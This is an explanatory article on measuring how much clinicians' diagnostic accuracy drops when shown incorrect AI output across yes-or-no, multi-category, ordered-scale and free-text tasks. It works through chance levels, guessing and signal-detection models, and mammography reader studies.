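# Comparing clinicians' accuracy losses from wrong AI output across diagnostic task formats

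## What is measured when clinicians are shown wrong AI output

Some clinicians now make diagnoses while viewing output from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a mark on a mammogram, a suggested category for a tumour, or a paragraph from a chatbot. Some of that output is wrong, and clinicians who see wrong output tend to make more mistakes than they would have made without AI. Researchers measure this effect in experiments, usually as a fall in accuracy in percentage points.

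Published accuracy losses vary widely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists who sorted mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, the standard reporting scale for breast imaging, scored about 60 points lower when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues found that the share of cancers caught by British screening readers was 32 points lower when the AI had missed them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who wrote out their diagnoses scored 14 points lower when chatbot advice contained deliberate errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues found that hospital clinicians who worked through written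 cases of respiratory failure scored 11 points lower with a biased model.

A fall in accuracy depends both on how readily clinicians follow the AI and on how the researchers built the test. The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell more than five times as much as the hospital clinicians', but those two figures alone are not enough to tell whether the radiologists were that much more easily misled.

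### Reader studies and wrong-AI cases

Most of these numbers come from reader studies, in which researchers ask clinicians to interpret a fixed set of cases with known answers, often with and without AI, and count the correct answers. The cases may be images, electrocardiograms or vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient). *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 29 used images or video, 12 used vignettes and 4 used electrocardiograms. Nearly all were surveys or laboratory simulations, and only two took place in working clinics. The review left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, which would exclude both mammography experiments above, because Dratsch and colleagues recruited 27 radiologists and Taib and colleagues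 10 readers.

Studies commonly set up the comparison in one of two ways. In a paired design, the same clinicians read the same cases twice, with a gap long enough for them to forget the details. Taib and colleagues waited six weeks. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 patches of tissue, then did so again with AI two weeks later. Other studies split the clinicians at random. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 11 physicians read 16 vignettes alone and another 11 read them with a list of ten diagnoses from an AI. Pairing cancels out differences in skill between clinicians, which matter a good deal with groups of 11, but separate groups avoid the risk that a clinician remembers a case from the first round.

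A wrong-AI case is one in which the clinician sees AI output that is incorrect by the study's reference standard, meaning whatever the researchers accept as the truth about the case. Taib and colleagues used pathology or three years of follow-up, which is about as firm as a standard gets in breast screening. When a panel of experts decides the correct answer instead, other experts might have defended an output that the study counts as wrong.

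Researchers also need a rule for when an output is wrong. In the trial with the ten-diagnosis lists, they counted the AI as wrong only when the confirmed diagnosis was missing from the list, which happened in 8 of the 16 vignettes. If they had judged only the top entry, they would have counted at least 8 wrong cases. In detection tasks, the AI may be wrong because it leaves a cancer unmarked, so the clinician sees an image with no marks.

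Wrong outputs are either planted or natural. A planted error is one that researchers wrote or altered, as when Dratsch and colleagues presented their own suggestions as those of an AI system. A natural error is a mistake that a working system made. Jackson and colleagues found that the study designers controlled the advice in 12 of 45 studies.

### Accuracy loss

Unaided accuracy is the share of cases that a clinician gets right without seeing any AI output. The accuracy loss is

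accuracy loss = unaided accuracy − aided accuracy,

with both terms taken from the same wrong-AI cases. Suppose a clinician reads 40 images of skin lesions and chooses one diagnosis for each from a fixed list. Some weeks later the clinician reads them again with an AI system that is wrong on 12 of them. The counts of correct answers might look like this:

| Cases | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
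|---|---|---|
| 12 on which the AI is wrong | 9 (75%) | 6 (50%) |
| 28 on which the AI is right | 21 (75%) | 25 (89%) |
| All 40 | 30 (75%) | 31 (77.5%) |

The accuracy loss is 75 minus 50, or 25 points. The clinician still improved slightly over all 40 cases, because the gains on the 28 cases with correct output outweighed the losses on the 12 with wrong output. Averaging over both kinds of case can hide the loss altogether, and only 13 of the 45 studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues reported results separately for correct and incorrect advice.

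Comparing the two entries in the right-hand column of the same table gives a larger number. With AI, the clinician is right on 89% of the cases where the advice is correct and 50% of the cases where it is wrong, a gap of 39 points. That gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice, and it may also reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets of cases.

The 60-point figure from Dratsch and colleagues is a gap of this second kind, between 79.7% correct with right suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. They had no unaided readings for comparison, a limitation they acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The 14 points in the chatbot trial are the difference between two groups of physicians. One received error-free recommendations, and the other received errors in three of six vignettes. Jabbour and colleagues did measure clinicians without AI, but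 each clinician's two unaided vignettes were different from the three they saw with biased predictions, according to Physician's Weekly. Of the four published figures, only the 32 points from Taib and colleagues is an accuracy loss in the strict sense.

Percentage points and per cent are easy to confuse. A fall from 75% to 50% is 25 percentage points, but it is also 33 per cent, since the clinician has lost a third of the correct answers. Taib and colleagues' readers went from 71% to 39%, a fall of 32 points or 45 per cent. Summaries often print one unit for the other. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) gives the loss in the Jabbour experiment as 11.3%, although that number is the difference between two accuracies and should be in points. A relative increase can also be misread as points. An older meta-analysis that Rosbach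 and colleagues cite found that faulty decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%. If that is a relative increase, a clinician who errs on 20% of cases alone would err on about 25% with the faulty system, a loss of only 5 points.

Two further measures, sensitivity and specificity, split accuracy by whether the patient has the disease. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease that the clinician identifies, and specificity is the share of cases without the disease that the clinician correctly clears. If 20 of 100 women in a test set have cancer and a reader recalls 15 of them, the reader's sensitivity is 75%. If the reader also clears 72 of the 80 healthy women, specificity is 90%. When the AI's errors are all missed cancers, the accuracy loss from wrong output is a loss of sensitivity.

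When the AI's errors are false alarms, the wrong-AI cases are all healthy, so any loss of accuracy is a loss of specificity. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested this by adding false AI findings to scans of brain arteries. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI and 7 of 30 with the false findings. If any higher rating counts as a false alarm, their specificity on these cases fell by 40 percentage points. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without AI. Accuracy can also improve when the AI is wrong. On healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers in Taib and colleagues' study did better with the AI than without it.

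### Automation bias

The usual explanation for these losses is automation bias, which Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes as a tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. Sánchez traces the idea to human factors research in aviation. Rosbach and colleagues divide the resulting errors into two types. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a cancer that the AI left unmarked. In a commission error, a person adopts a wrong output without checking it.

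An accuracy loss measures this tendency only indirectly. In the 12 wrong-AI cases in the table, the clinician was right on 9 at first and on 6 with AI, but that net fall of 3 could come about in many ways. For example, the clinician might have changed 4 of the 9 correct answers to the AI's wrong answer and corrected one of the 3 initial mistakes. Of the 2 remaining mistakes, one might have matched the AI's answer from the start. The switch rate, the share of initially correct answers that the clinician changed to the AI's wrong one, would then be 4 in 9, or 44%. The following rate, the share of all wrong-AI cases in which the final answer matches the AI's, would be 5 in 12, or 42%. The accuracy loss is 25 percentage points however the net fall of 3 came about.

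Even the switch rate is an imperfect measure, because clinicians who read the same image twice sometimes change their minds without AI. Clinicians who sensibly give some weight to a system that is usually right will also lose accuracy when it is wrong, so a loss does not by itself show that they rely on it too much. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians lost a similar amount of accuracy whether the same incorrect advice was attributed to an AI or a human expert. When clinicians can choose whether to look at the advice, the average loss can understate the effect of wrong output, because it includes people who may never have seen the errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in the chatbot trial consulted the advice.

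Some researchers therefore count how often clinicians follow wrong AI output. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts abandoned correct first-round estimates after inaccurate AI guidance at a rate of about 7%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a breast-imaging experiment with trainee doctors in which an error counted as automation bias only when the trainee's answer matched the AI's incorrect suggestion.

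### Four task formats

The experiments put four broad kinds of question to clinicians.

| Format | Example question | Answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no detection | Does this mammogram show something that calls for further tests? | Yes or no |
| Diagnosis from many categories | Which diagnosis fits this skin lesion? | One entry from a fixed list without any order, such as melanoma, common mole, basal cell carcinoma and four others |
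| Ordered scale | Which BI-RADS category fits this mammogram? | One category from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (highly suspicious of cancer) |
| Free text | What are the most likely diagnoses for this patient? | Up to three diagnoses in the clinician's own words |

The simplest format is the yes-or-no question. Radiologists in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* looked at each set of mammograms and either flagged it or did not. Skin-lesion tasks have more possible wrong answers, and the labels have no order. On an ordered scale, some wrong answers are nearer to the truth than others. Besides BI-RADS, the best-known example is Gleason grading, which pathologists use to rank how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. Free-text tasks give clinicians no list of answers to choose from. The physicians who saw the ten-diagnosis lists had two minutes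 per vignette to write down their diagnoses, according to the main account of that trial, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*. A blind guess is right half the time on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question and almost never in free text.

Some tasks fall between formats. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians how likely each of three named conditions was to be the cause of a patient's respiratory failure, which is closer to three yes-or-no questions about one vignette than to an open diagnosis.

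Besides which accuracy figures they compare, studies differ in answer format, scoring rule and case design, all of which affect the size of the loss. The scoring rule determines which answers count as correct. In the experiment with trainee doctors, a BI-RADS answer only had to fall in the same group as the true category (1–2, 3 or 4–5), so a 4 in place of a 5 counted as correct. In the trial with the ten-diagnosis lists, an answer was correct if any of the physician's three diagnoses was right. Case design covers whether the clinician sees a written vignette or a patient's images, whether the errors are planted or natural, and how often they occur. The AI output was wrong in 12 of the 40 test mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, 28 of 60 in the study by Taib and colleagues, and half of the predictions that Jabbour and colleagues showed each clinician.

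## Chance levels and the largest loss a task allows

A blind guess is right far more often on a yes-or-no question than on a free-text one, so researchers compare accuracy with a chance level, the score that guessing would produce. The term has at least three meanings, which can give very different numbers for the same test. None of them is the lowest score a clinician can get when the AI is wrong.

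### Three meanings of chance

The simplest chance level is the accuracy of guessing evenly among K options, which is 1/K, or 50% with two options, 20% with five and 14.3% with seven. Another is the accuracy of always naming the most common category. A third, usually called chance agreement, is how often the reader and the reference standard would match if each kept its usual mix of answers but those answers were assigned to cases at random.

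Three chance levels can be calculated from an example in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025). Two obstetricians label the same 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal. Obstetrician A calls 6 abnormal, obstetrician C calls 9 abnormal, and they agree on 17. If A's labels are the reference standard, C is 85% accurate. Guessing with even odds would score 50% on average, and calling every recording normal would score 70%, because A called 14 of the 20 normal. The agreement expected by chance is 52%, the sum of 0.30 × 0.45 (both say "abnormal") and 0.70 × 0.55 (both say "normal").

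The three figures differ more when there are more categories. Suppose a test set has 100 skin lesions: 60 common moles, 10 melanomas, 10 basal cell carcinomas and 5 of each of four other diagnoses. A reader answers "mole" 50 times, "melanoma" 20 times, "basal cell carcinoma" 10 times and each of the other four 5 times.

| Chance level | 20 heart-rate recordings, 2 labels | 100 skin lesions, 7 diagnoses |
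|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 50% | 14.3% |
| Always naming the commonest category | 70% | 60% |
| Chance agreement | 52% | 34% |

A reader who diagnoses 55 of the 100 lesions correctly scores almost four times as high as someone guessing evenly among the diagnoses, but lower than someone who calls every lesion a mole.

Kappa, a common statistic of agreement between readers, relies on an estimate of chance agreement that has critics. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* summarises their objection that the calculation treats raters as if they always guess, which they do not. Two readers may call most cases positive because most cases are positive and both can see it, yet the calculation attributes much of their agreement to chance.

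The wrong-AI cases are only part of the test set and usually not representative of it, so a chance level calculated for the whole set can be badly off for the cases on which researchers measure the loss. If the AI's errors in a mammography study are all missed cancers, calling every woman healthy scores 0% on the wrong-AI cases, however well it scores overall. Recalling one woman in ten at random would catch 10% of those cancers. Only guessing with even odds is unaffected by the mix of cases, because it is right half the time on both cancers and healthy women.

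### Why the floor is zero

A reader who follows every wrong AI output scores 0 on those cases, because each output points to an incorrect answer. A reader who starts at 80% on a yes-or-no task can therefore lose all 80 points. The limit would be 30 points, the distance to chance, if wrong advice did no more than leave clinicians guessing.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes how accuracy depends on following the AI in a task with two options, in which lay people decided whether to grant a loan. As the share of recommendations that people follow approaches 100%, their accuracy approaches the AI's. Below that, accuracy also depends on which recommendations they follow. If the AI is right on two thirds of the cases and people follow it on two thirds, they could score 100% by overriding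 only its mistakes, or 33.3% by overriding only its correct recommendations. On the cases where the AI is wrong, accuracy depends only on how many recommendations people follow, because with two options every override is correct. A person who follows the wrong recommendation on three of four loans therefore scores 25%.

The largest possible accuracy loss is therefore the unaided accuracy itself. The inexperienced readers in the brain aneurysm experiment cleared 19 of 30 readings without AI, so they could have lost at most 63 points, and they lost 40. The screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study found 71% of the cancers when reading alone and 39% when the AI had missed them, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The maximum loss depends on case selection as much as on format. If researchers pick hard cases on which clinicians score 40% unaided, even complete deference to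 wrong AI output can't lower accuracy by more than 40 points.

A score equal to the chance level does not show that clinicians were guessing. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were right on 19.8% of the mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, and guessing evenly among the five categories would give 20%. Radiologists who copied the AI on four fifths of those mammograms and read the rest correctly would also have scored 20%.

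The clinician's lowest possible accuracy is zero only if researchers score the AI and the clinician by the same rule. If they count an AI output as wrong whenever it misses the exact category, but accept a neighbouring category from the clinician, a clinician who copies a near miss gets credit for it, and accuracy cannot fall to zero.

### The guessing model

The number of answer options can change the accuracy loss even if clinicians behave in the same way. Test designers have long used a simple model that shows this, in which a person either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the choices. Frary (1988), in the teaching module *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, traces the model to the early days of multiple-choice exams, when critics complained that candidates could score by luck and designers wanted a formula to remove the points gained that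 way.

Let p be the share of cases on which the reader knows the answer. The reader guesses on the rest, and gets one in K of those right, so

unaided accuracy = p + (1 − p) / K.

Now suppose that readers know the answer in 60% of cases (p = 60%) and guess in the rest. Suppose also that when the AI is wrong, they keep the answers they know but always replace their guesses with the AI's answer. Their accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong is then 60% in every format, and the loss is the accuracy that correct guesses would have added.

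| Options | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy with wrong AI | Accuracy loss | Answers matching the AI's wrong one, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 20% and 40% |
| 7 | 65.7% | 60% | 5.7 points | 5.7% and 40% |
| Free text | about 60% | 60% | about 0 | about 0% and 40% |

In all three rows, the readers know the same share of answers and give in to the AI on the same 40% of cases. Yet the loss is three and a half times as large with two options as with seven, and it is close to zero in free text, where a blind guess is almost never right.

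The last column of the table shows the opposite pattern, with a larger effect when there are more options. In the two-option task, the AI raises agreement with its wrong answer by only 20 points, because half of the guessers would have chosen that answer anyway. With seven options, it raises agreement by 34.3 points. Of these, 5.7 come from guesses that would have been right, and 28.6 come from guesses that would have been wrong in some other way, such as a melanoma that the reader would have called a benign keratosis and now calls a mole. Those 28.6 points don't affect accuracy, because one wrong answer has replaced another. The change might still matter a good deal to the patient, if one error leads to a biopsy and the other to being sent home.

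### When wrong advice overrides knowledge

The guessing model is generous to clinicians, who never give up an answer they know. The opposite extreme is a replacement model, in which the AI's wrong answer takes the place of a fixed share of all answers, whatever the reader knew. If that share is 40%, the reader keeps 60% of the answers that would have been right:

| Options | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy with wrong AI | Accuracy loss |
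|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 48% | 32 points |
| 7 | 65.7% | 39.4% | 26.3 points |
| Free text | about 60% | about 36% | about 24 points |

The format still matters here, but much less than under the guessing model. The loss is always 40% of unaided accuracy, so it differs between formats only because unaided accuracy does. The loss on a two-option task is 1.2 times the loss on a seven-option task, compared with 3.5 times under the guessing model.

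Real clinicians presumably fall somewhere in between, and one formula covers the whole range. If a is the share of known answers that give way to the AI's wrong answer, and b is the share of guesses that do, then

accuracy loss = a × p + b × (1 − p) / K.

The number of options affects only the part of the loss that comes from guesses. Suppose clinicians abandon one in ten of the answers they know and all of their guesses. With p still at 60%, they lose 26 points with two options, 11.7 with seven and about 6 in free text. A loss in free text therefore comes almost entirely from clinicians giving up answers they knew, whereas a loss of the same size on a yes-or-no task could come entirely from clinicians who were guessing and followed the AI.

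Deferring to a usually reliable system is sensible for a clinician who has no view of a case, but giving up a correct diagnosis made on good grounds is harder to defend, so that kind of loss is more worrying.

Comparing losses on easy and hard cases can distinguish the two models. Assume a two-option task and, for the replacement model, that 40% of answers are again replaced. On cases where readers know 90% of the answers, the guessing model predicts a loss of 5 points and the replacement model a loss of 38. On cases where they know only 20%, the predicted losses are 40 and 24 points. Losses concentrated on hard cases would suggest that advice mainly fills gaps in knowledge.

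There is some evidence for that pattern outside medicine. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to find the true exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which was wrong on 6 of 30 test mazes. When participants saw only the AI's suggestion, with no explanation, they accepted wrong suggestions more often on medium mazes than on easy ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to checking the AI's answer taking more effort on a harder maze. Their result fits the guessing model better than the replacement model, though it comes from crowd workers solving puzzles. Some of the increase may also be unrelated to the AI, because people make more mistakes on harder mazes and a few of those will coincide with the wrong suggestion.

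### Accidental agreement with the AI's wrong answer

The following rate, the share of wrong-AI cases that end with the AI's wrong answer, includes errors the clinician would have made without the AI. A two-option task has only one wrong answer, so every error on a wrong-AI case matches the AI's, and the following rate equals the error rate on those cases. A radiologist who is 80% accurate alone has a following rate of 20% before seeing any AI output.

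Vasconcelos and colleagues chose their task with chance levels in mind. They define overreliance as agreeing with an incorrect AI, and note that random guessing alone would produce 50% overreliance on a binary task. Their mazes have four exits, which lowers this to 25%.

If a clinician's errors spread evenly over the wrong options in a task with K options, one error in K − 1 matches the AI's wrong answer. A random guesser in a four-exit maze errs 75% of the time, and a third of those errors match, which again gives 25%. In the seven-option example above, the unaided reader errs on 34.3% of cases and matches the AI's wrong answer on a sixth of those, or 5.7% of all cases. Accidental agreement would therefore obscure a modest effect in a yes-or-no study but matter little in a skin-lesion study, provided the errors do spread evenly.

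With two options, it is also impossible to tell why accuracy fell. A reader who drops from 80% to 60% may have taken the AI's answer whenever they would otherwise have guessed, or may have taken it on a quarter of all cases, whether or not they knew the answer. The following rate is 40% either way. With seven options, a fall from 65.7% to 60% gives a following rate of 40% if the AI's answer replaced only guesses, but the rate can be as low as about 14% if it replaced known and guessed answers alike. The following rate therefore adds information about behaviour only when a task has more than one wrong option.

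One remedy is to record the clinician's answer before showing the AI's. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, distinguish studies that count every agreement with a wrong AI from stricter ones that look only at cases where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use the stricter approach. They asked lay participants to sort fictitious patients into common cold, influenza and dengue fever, before and after seeing the AI's advice. They argue that if the first answer already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or held the same view.

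Studies outside medicine often have people decide first, then give them the AI's advice and a chance to revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found this design in 20 studies, about 90% of those it covered. Without an unaided answer, true reliance cannot be separated from an outcome that might have occurred without the AI, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had no unaided readings, so the radiologists might have given some of the same wrong answers without the AI's suggestions.

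Asking for a first answer still misses some cases in which people follow wrong advice. Von Felten and colleagues use a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues that has two outcomes for cases with wrong advice: the person starts out correct and stays correct, or starts out correct and changes. The switch rate is the share of these initially correct cases in which the person changes. A person who starts with influenza, sees a wrong suggestion of dengue, and moves to dengue when the truth is a common cold fits neither outcome. This cannot happen on a two-option task, which has only one wrong answer. Under the guessing model with seven options, it happens on 28.6% of all wrong-AI cases, while guessers abandon a correct answer on only 5.7%. A task with many categories can therefore have a low switch rate even when people often follow wrong advice.

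### Where the models break down

Both models are highly simplified, and test designers doubt the assumptions behind the guessing model. Roberts lists these assumptions in *Let's Talk About the "Correction for Guessing" Formula*: a person either knows the answer or does not, with no partial knowledge; a person who knows it answers correctly; and every incorrect answer comes from a random guess. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that people either know or guess at random "usually totally implausible".

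The most common departure from blind guessing is partial knowledge, which often lets people rule out some options. In one of Frary's exercises, a candidate faces 24 questions with five choices each and can eliminate two choices on every question. Guessing among the remaining three gets 8 right on average, compared with about 5 from blind guessing. Clinicians often rule out options too. A dermatologist who cannot name a lesion may still be sure that it is either a melanoma or an unusual mole, which turns a seven-option question into a two-option one.

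If a reader knows 60% of the answers and can narrow every other case to two candidates, unaided accuracy on the seven-option task is 80%, rather than the 65.7% expected from guessing among all seven options. If the AI then wrongly names the other candidate and the reader always follows it when unsure, accuracy falls by 20 points, as it would in a two-option task. If the AI instead suggests one of the five diagnoses the reader has already excluded, the reader may ignore it and lose nothing. The loss therefore depends on which options the reader is still considering and whether the AI's wrong answer is among them. The length of the answer list is only an upper limit on K.

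The rule that one error in K − 1 matches the AI's is also unreliable when some wrong options are much more plausible than others. An AI trained on the same kind of images might well confuse the same pairs of diagnoses as the reader. If half of the reader's errors on the seven-option task go to the look-alike that the AI also picks, accidental agreement rises from 5.7% to about 17%, and a following rate that seemed to show influence may partly reflect errors the reader would have made without the AI.

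People can also be confidently wrong, which Frary calls misinformation. He points out that when a test deducts points for wrong answers, a misinformed candidate who guesses among the remaining choices does worse than one who leaves the question blank, because the guesser has already excluded the right answer. If a reader knows 60% of the answers, is sure of a wrong answer on 20%, and guesses on the remaining 20%, unaided accuracy on a two-option task is 70%. If the reader takes the AI's wrong answers only when guessing, accuracy falls to 60%. The loss is 10 points, where the plain guessing model gave 20, because wrong advice cannot lower accuracy on cases the reader already gets wrong.

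Even people who think they are guessing may know something. In a 1977 experiment by Rowley and Traub, listed in Frary's bibliography, people who believed they were totally ignorant of an answer still beat chance. Angoff and Schrader (1984) found no reason to think that people who had left questions blank would have done better than chance on them, though a later reanalysis of their data reached a partly different conclusion. As early as 1962, Chernoff's *The Scoring of Multiple Choice Questionnaires* included a model of partial knowledge.

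Signal detection theory, which engineers and mathematicians first worked out for radar and psychologists then applied to perception, does away with the line between knowing and guessing altogether. Each option gives the observer some amount of apparent evidence, which varies randomly from trial to trial. The correct option gives more on average, by an amount called d′ ("d prime"), and the observer picks whichever option gives the most. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d′ for M-alternative forced choice*, tabulate the resulting accuracy for M options using the formula

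P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(M−1) dx,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. The integral is the probability that the correct option's evidence exceeds that of all M − 1 wrong options.

An observer who is right 80% of the time with two options has a d′ of 1.19. With seven options and the same d′, the table gives an accuracy of about 48%, compared with 65.7% under the guessing model. The d′ figure is lower because each added wrong option is another chance for noise to make a wrong answer seem better than the correct one, whereas the guessing model assumes that observers get the answers they know right however many options there are. Under the d′ model, the largest loss that wrong advice can cause is therefore 80 percentage points with two options and about 48 with seven.

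This model can treat wrong advice as extra evidence for the AI's option. Suppose the advice adds 1.19 units, which makes the wrong option look as good on average as the right one. With two options, accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, a loss of 30 points. With seven options, strengthening one wrong option by the same amount lowers accuracy from 48% to about 36%, a loss of 12 points. The loss is two and a half times as large with two options. In all three models, which are quite different, a given amount of influence tends to cause a larger loss in points when there are fewer options, but how much larger varies widely between them.

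Detection theory also fits diagnosis imperfectly. Hacker and Ratcliff's formula describes a choice among alternatives that are all present, as when an observer says which of two scans contains a tumour. A yes-or-no question about a single scan involves a threshold for saying yes, which advice can shift. The formula also gives every wrong option the same distribution of evidence, independent of the others. That may be tolerable for a short list of skin lesions, but not for a long one. With 1,000 options and a d′ of 1.19, the formula predicts accuracy under 3%. Physicians writing free-text diagnoses do far better, because most of the thousand diseases never come into question for a given patient.

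All of these calculations also assume that a clinician would know the same share of answers in every format. Frary gives a reason to doubt this. People can often recognise an answer that they could not have produced, so a multiple-choice version of a test gives higher scores than a written one even apart from lucky guesses, and he sees no theoretical basis for predicting how much higher. A clinician who knows the diagnosis in 60% of cases when choosing from a list of seven might be able to write it down unprompted in only 45%. Unaided accuracy would then be lower in the written format, so wrong AI output could reduce it by less.

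## Yes-or-no detection tasks

On a yes-or-no task, an AI system can miss disease, which can lower clinicians' sensitivity, or raise a false alarm, which can lower their specificity. A single accuracy figure for all wrong-AI cases averages the two effects, because accuracy on any set of cases is

accuracy = (share diseased × sensitivity) + (share healthy × specificity).

Among the cases the AI gets wrong, the diseased patients are the ones it missed and the healthy patients are the ones it falsely flagged. Suppose clinicians lose 30 percentage points of accuracy on the AI's misses and nothing on its false alarms. Their overall loss on these cases is 24 points if four fifths of the AI's errors are misses, and 6 points if one fifth are. The clinicians behave the same way in both scenarios, so the difference comes only from which cases the researchers chose.

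### Evidence strength and the decision threshold

Signal detection theory, which the previous section applied to choices among several options, treats a yes-or-no decision slightly differently. Each image gives the reader some strength of evidence for disease. That strength varies from case to case along a bell curve, and the curve for diseased patients lies further to the right than the curve for healthy ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. The reader sets a decision threshold and says yes to every image with stronger evidence than that. If t is the threshold, measured from the peak of the healthy curve, then

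sensitivity = Φ(d′ − t) and specificity = Φ(t),

where Φ is again the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point.

A reader with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1 has 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity. If the threshold rises to 1.5, sensitivity falls to 69% and specificity rises to 93%. The reader can still tell diseased from healthy patients equally well, since d′ has not changed, but needs more evidence to say yes.

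The same shift in threshold lowers sensitivity more at some starting levels than at others. When the threshold rises by 0.5 standard deviations, a reader who starts with a sensitivity of 84% loses 15 points, but a reader who starts at 98% loses only 4. At 84%, the threshold is one standard deviation below the peak of the diseased curve, where many patients lie, so a small increase makes the reader miss many more of them. At 98%, the threshold is in the thin tail of the curve, where there are few patients to miss. The largest loss from a shift of this size is about 20 points, from roughly 60% to 40%. The AI can therefore influence readers equally in two studies but cause very different losses because one study used easier cases.

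When AI misses a cancer, readers' sensitivity can fall for two reasons. A reader may take the lack of a mark as a sign of health and demand stronger evidence before saying yes, which is a threshold shift. Or the reader may search the unmarked image less carefully and never see the tumour, which weakens the evidence and lowers d′. To distinguish these, researchers also need readers' specificity on healthy images that the AI left unmarked, because a higher threshold would raise it but weaker evidence alone would not.

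### Mammograms read with and without AI

Taib and colleagues tested both kinds of AI error on the same readers. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read them again with Lunit's software, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 healthy women.

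| Cases | Median without AI | Median with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% sensitivity | 39% sensitivity | −32 points |
| 14 healthy women the AI marked | 21% specificity | 39% specificity | +18 points |

Each group had only 14 cases, so one case changes a reader's score by about 7 percentage points. The median reader found 10 of the 14 missed cancers alone and between 5 and 6 with the AI. Of the 14 healthy women, the median reader cleared 3 alone and between 5 and 6 with the AI. Both changes were statistically significant (p = 0.002 and p = 0.004), according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which reported on the full paper in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026.

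Reporting a single accuracy loss for the 28 cases where the AI was wrong would be misleading. If the medians are treated as averages, accuracy falls from 46% to 39%, a loss of 7 points, which is far from the result for either misses or false alarms. The figure also depends on the mix of the two. With 21 misses and 7 false alarms, the same readers would have lost about 20 points, and with 7 misses and 21 false alarms they would have gained about 5.

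The mix in ordinary screening is much more lopsided, because nearly all the women screened are healthy. Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), supposes that about 0.4% of North American women at screening have cancer. Among 10,000 women, an AI with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would miss 8 cancers and falsely mark 996 healthy women. If readers responded as they did in the experiment, their accuracy on the AI's errors would rise by more than 17 points, even though they would miss cancers they could have found alone.

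The reason specificity rose is less clear. Without AI, the readers recalled about four fifths of the healthy women in this group, so most of these mammograms must have looked suspicious to people too, as often happens with an AI's natural errors. One explanation is that the readers raised their general threshold for recall when they had the AI, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Both happened, but the fall in sensitivity corresponds to a shift of 0.8 standard deviations and the rise in specificity to a shift of 0.5, so the sizes match only roughly.

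The suspicion scores may also have reassured readers. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it for recall without the AI, and two did so with it. The study counts these marks as a false alarm, but a reader might reasonably have taken a score of 35 as a sign that the region was probably harmless. A third possible explanation is reading order. The aided reading always came second, so if readers become more reluctant to recall women when they repeat a test set, the comparison would include that change as well.

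The eye-tracking data suggest that readers gathered weaker evidence as well as shifting their threshold. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. On the false alarms, their fixations were slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues' interpretation that readers made less effort to search when the AI had failed to mark the right area, and so overlooked lesions. Reduced search may explain part of the loss, but the fixation rate fell by only 6%, while readers missed almost half of the cancers they had found alone.

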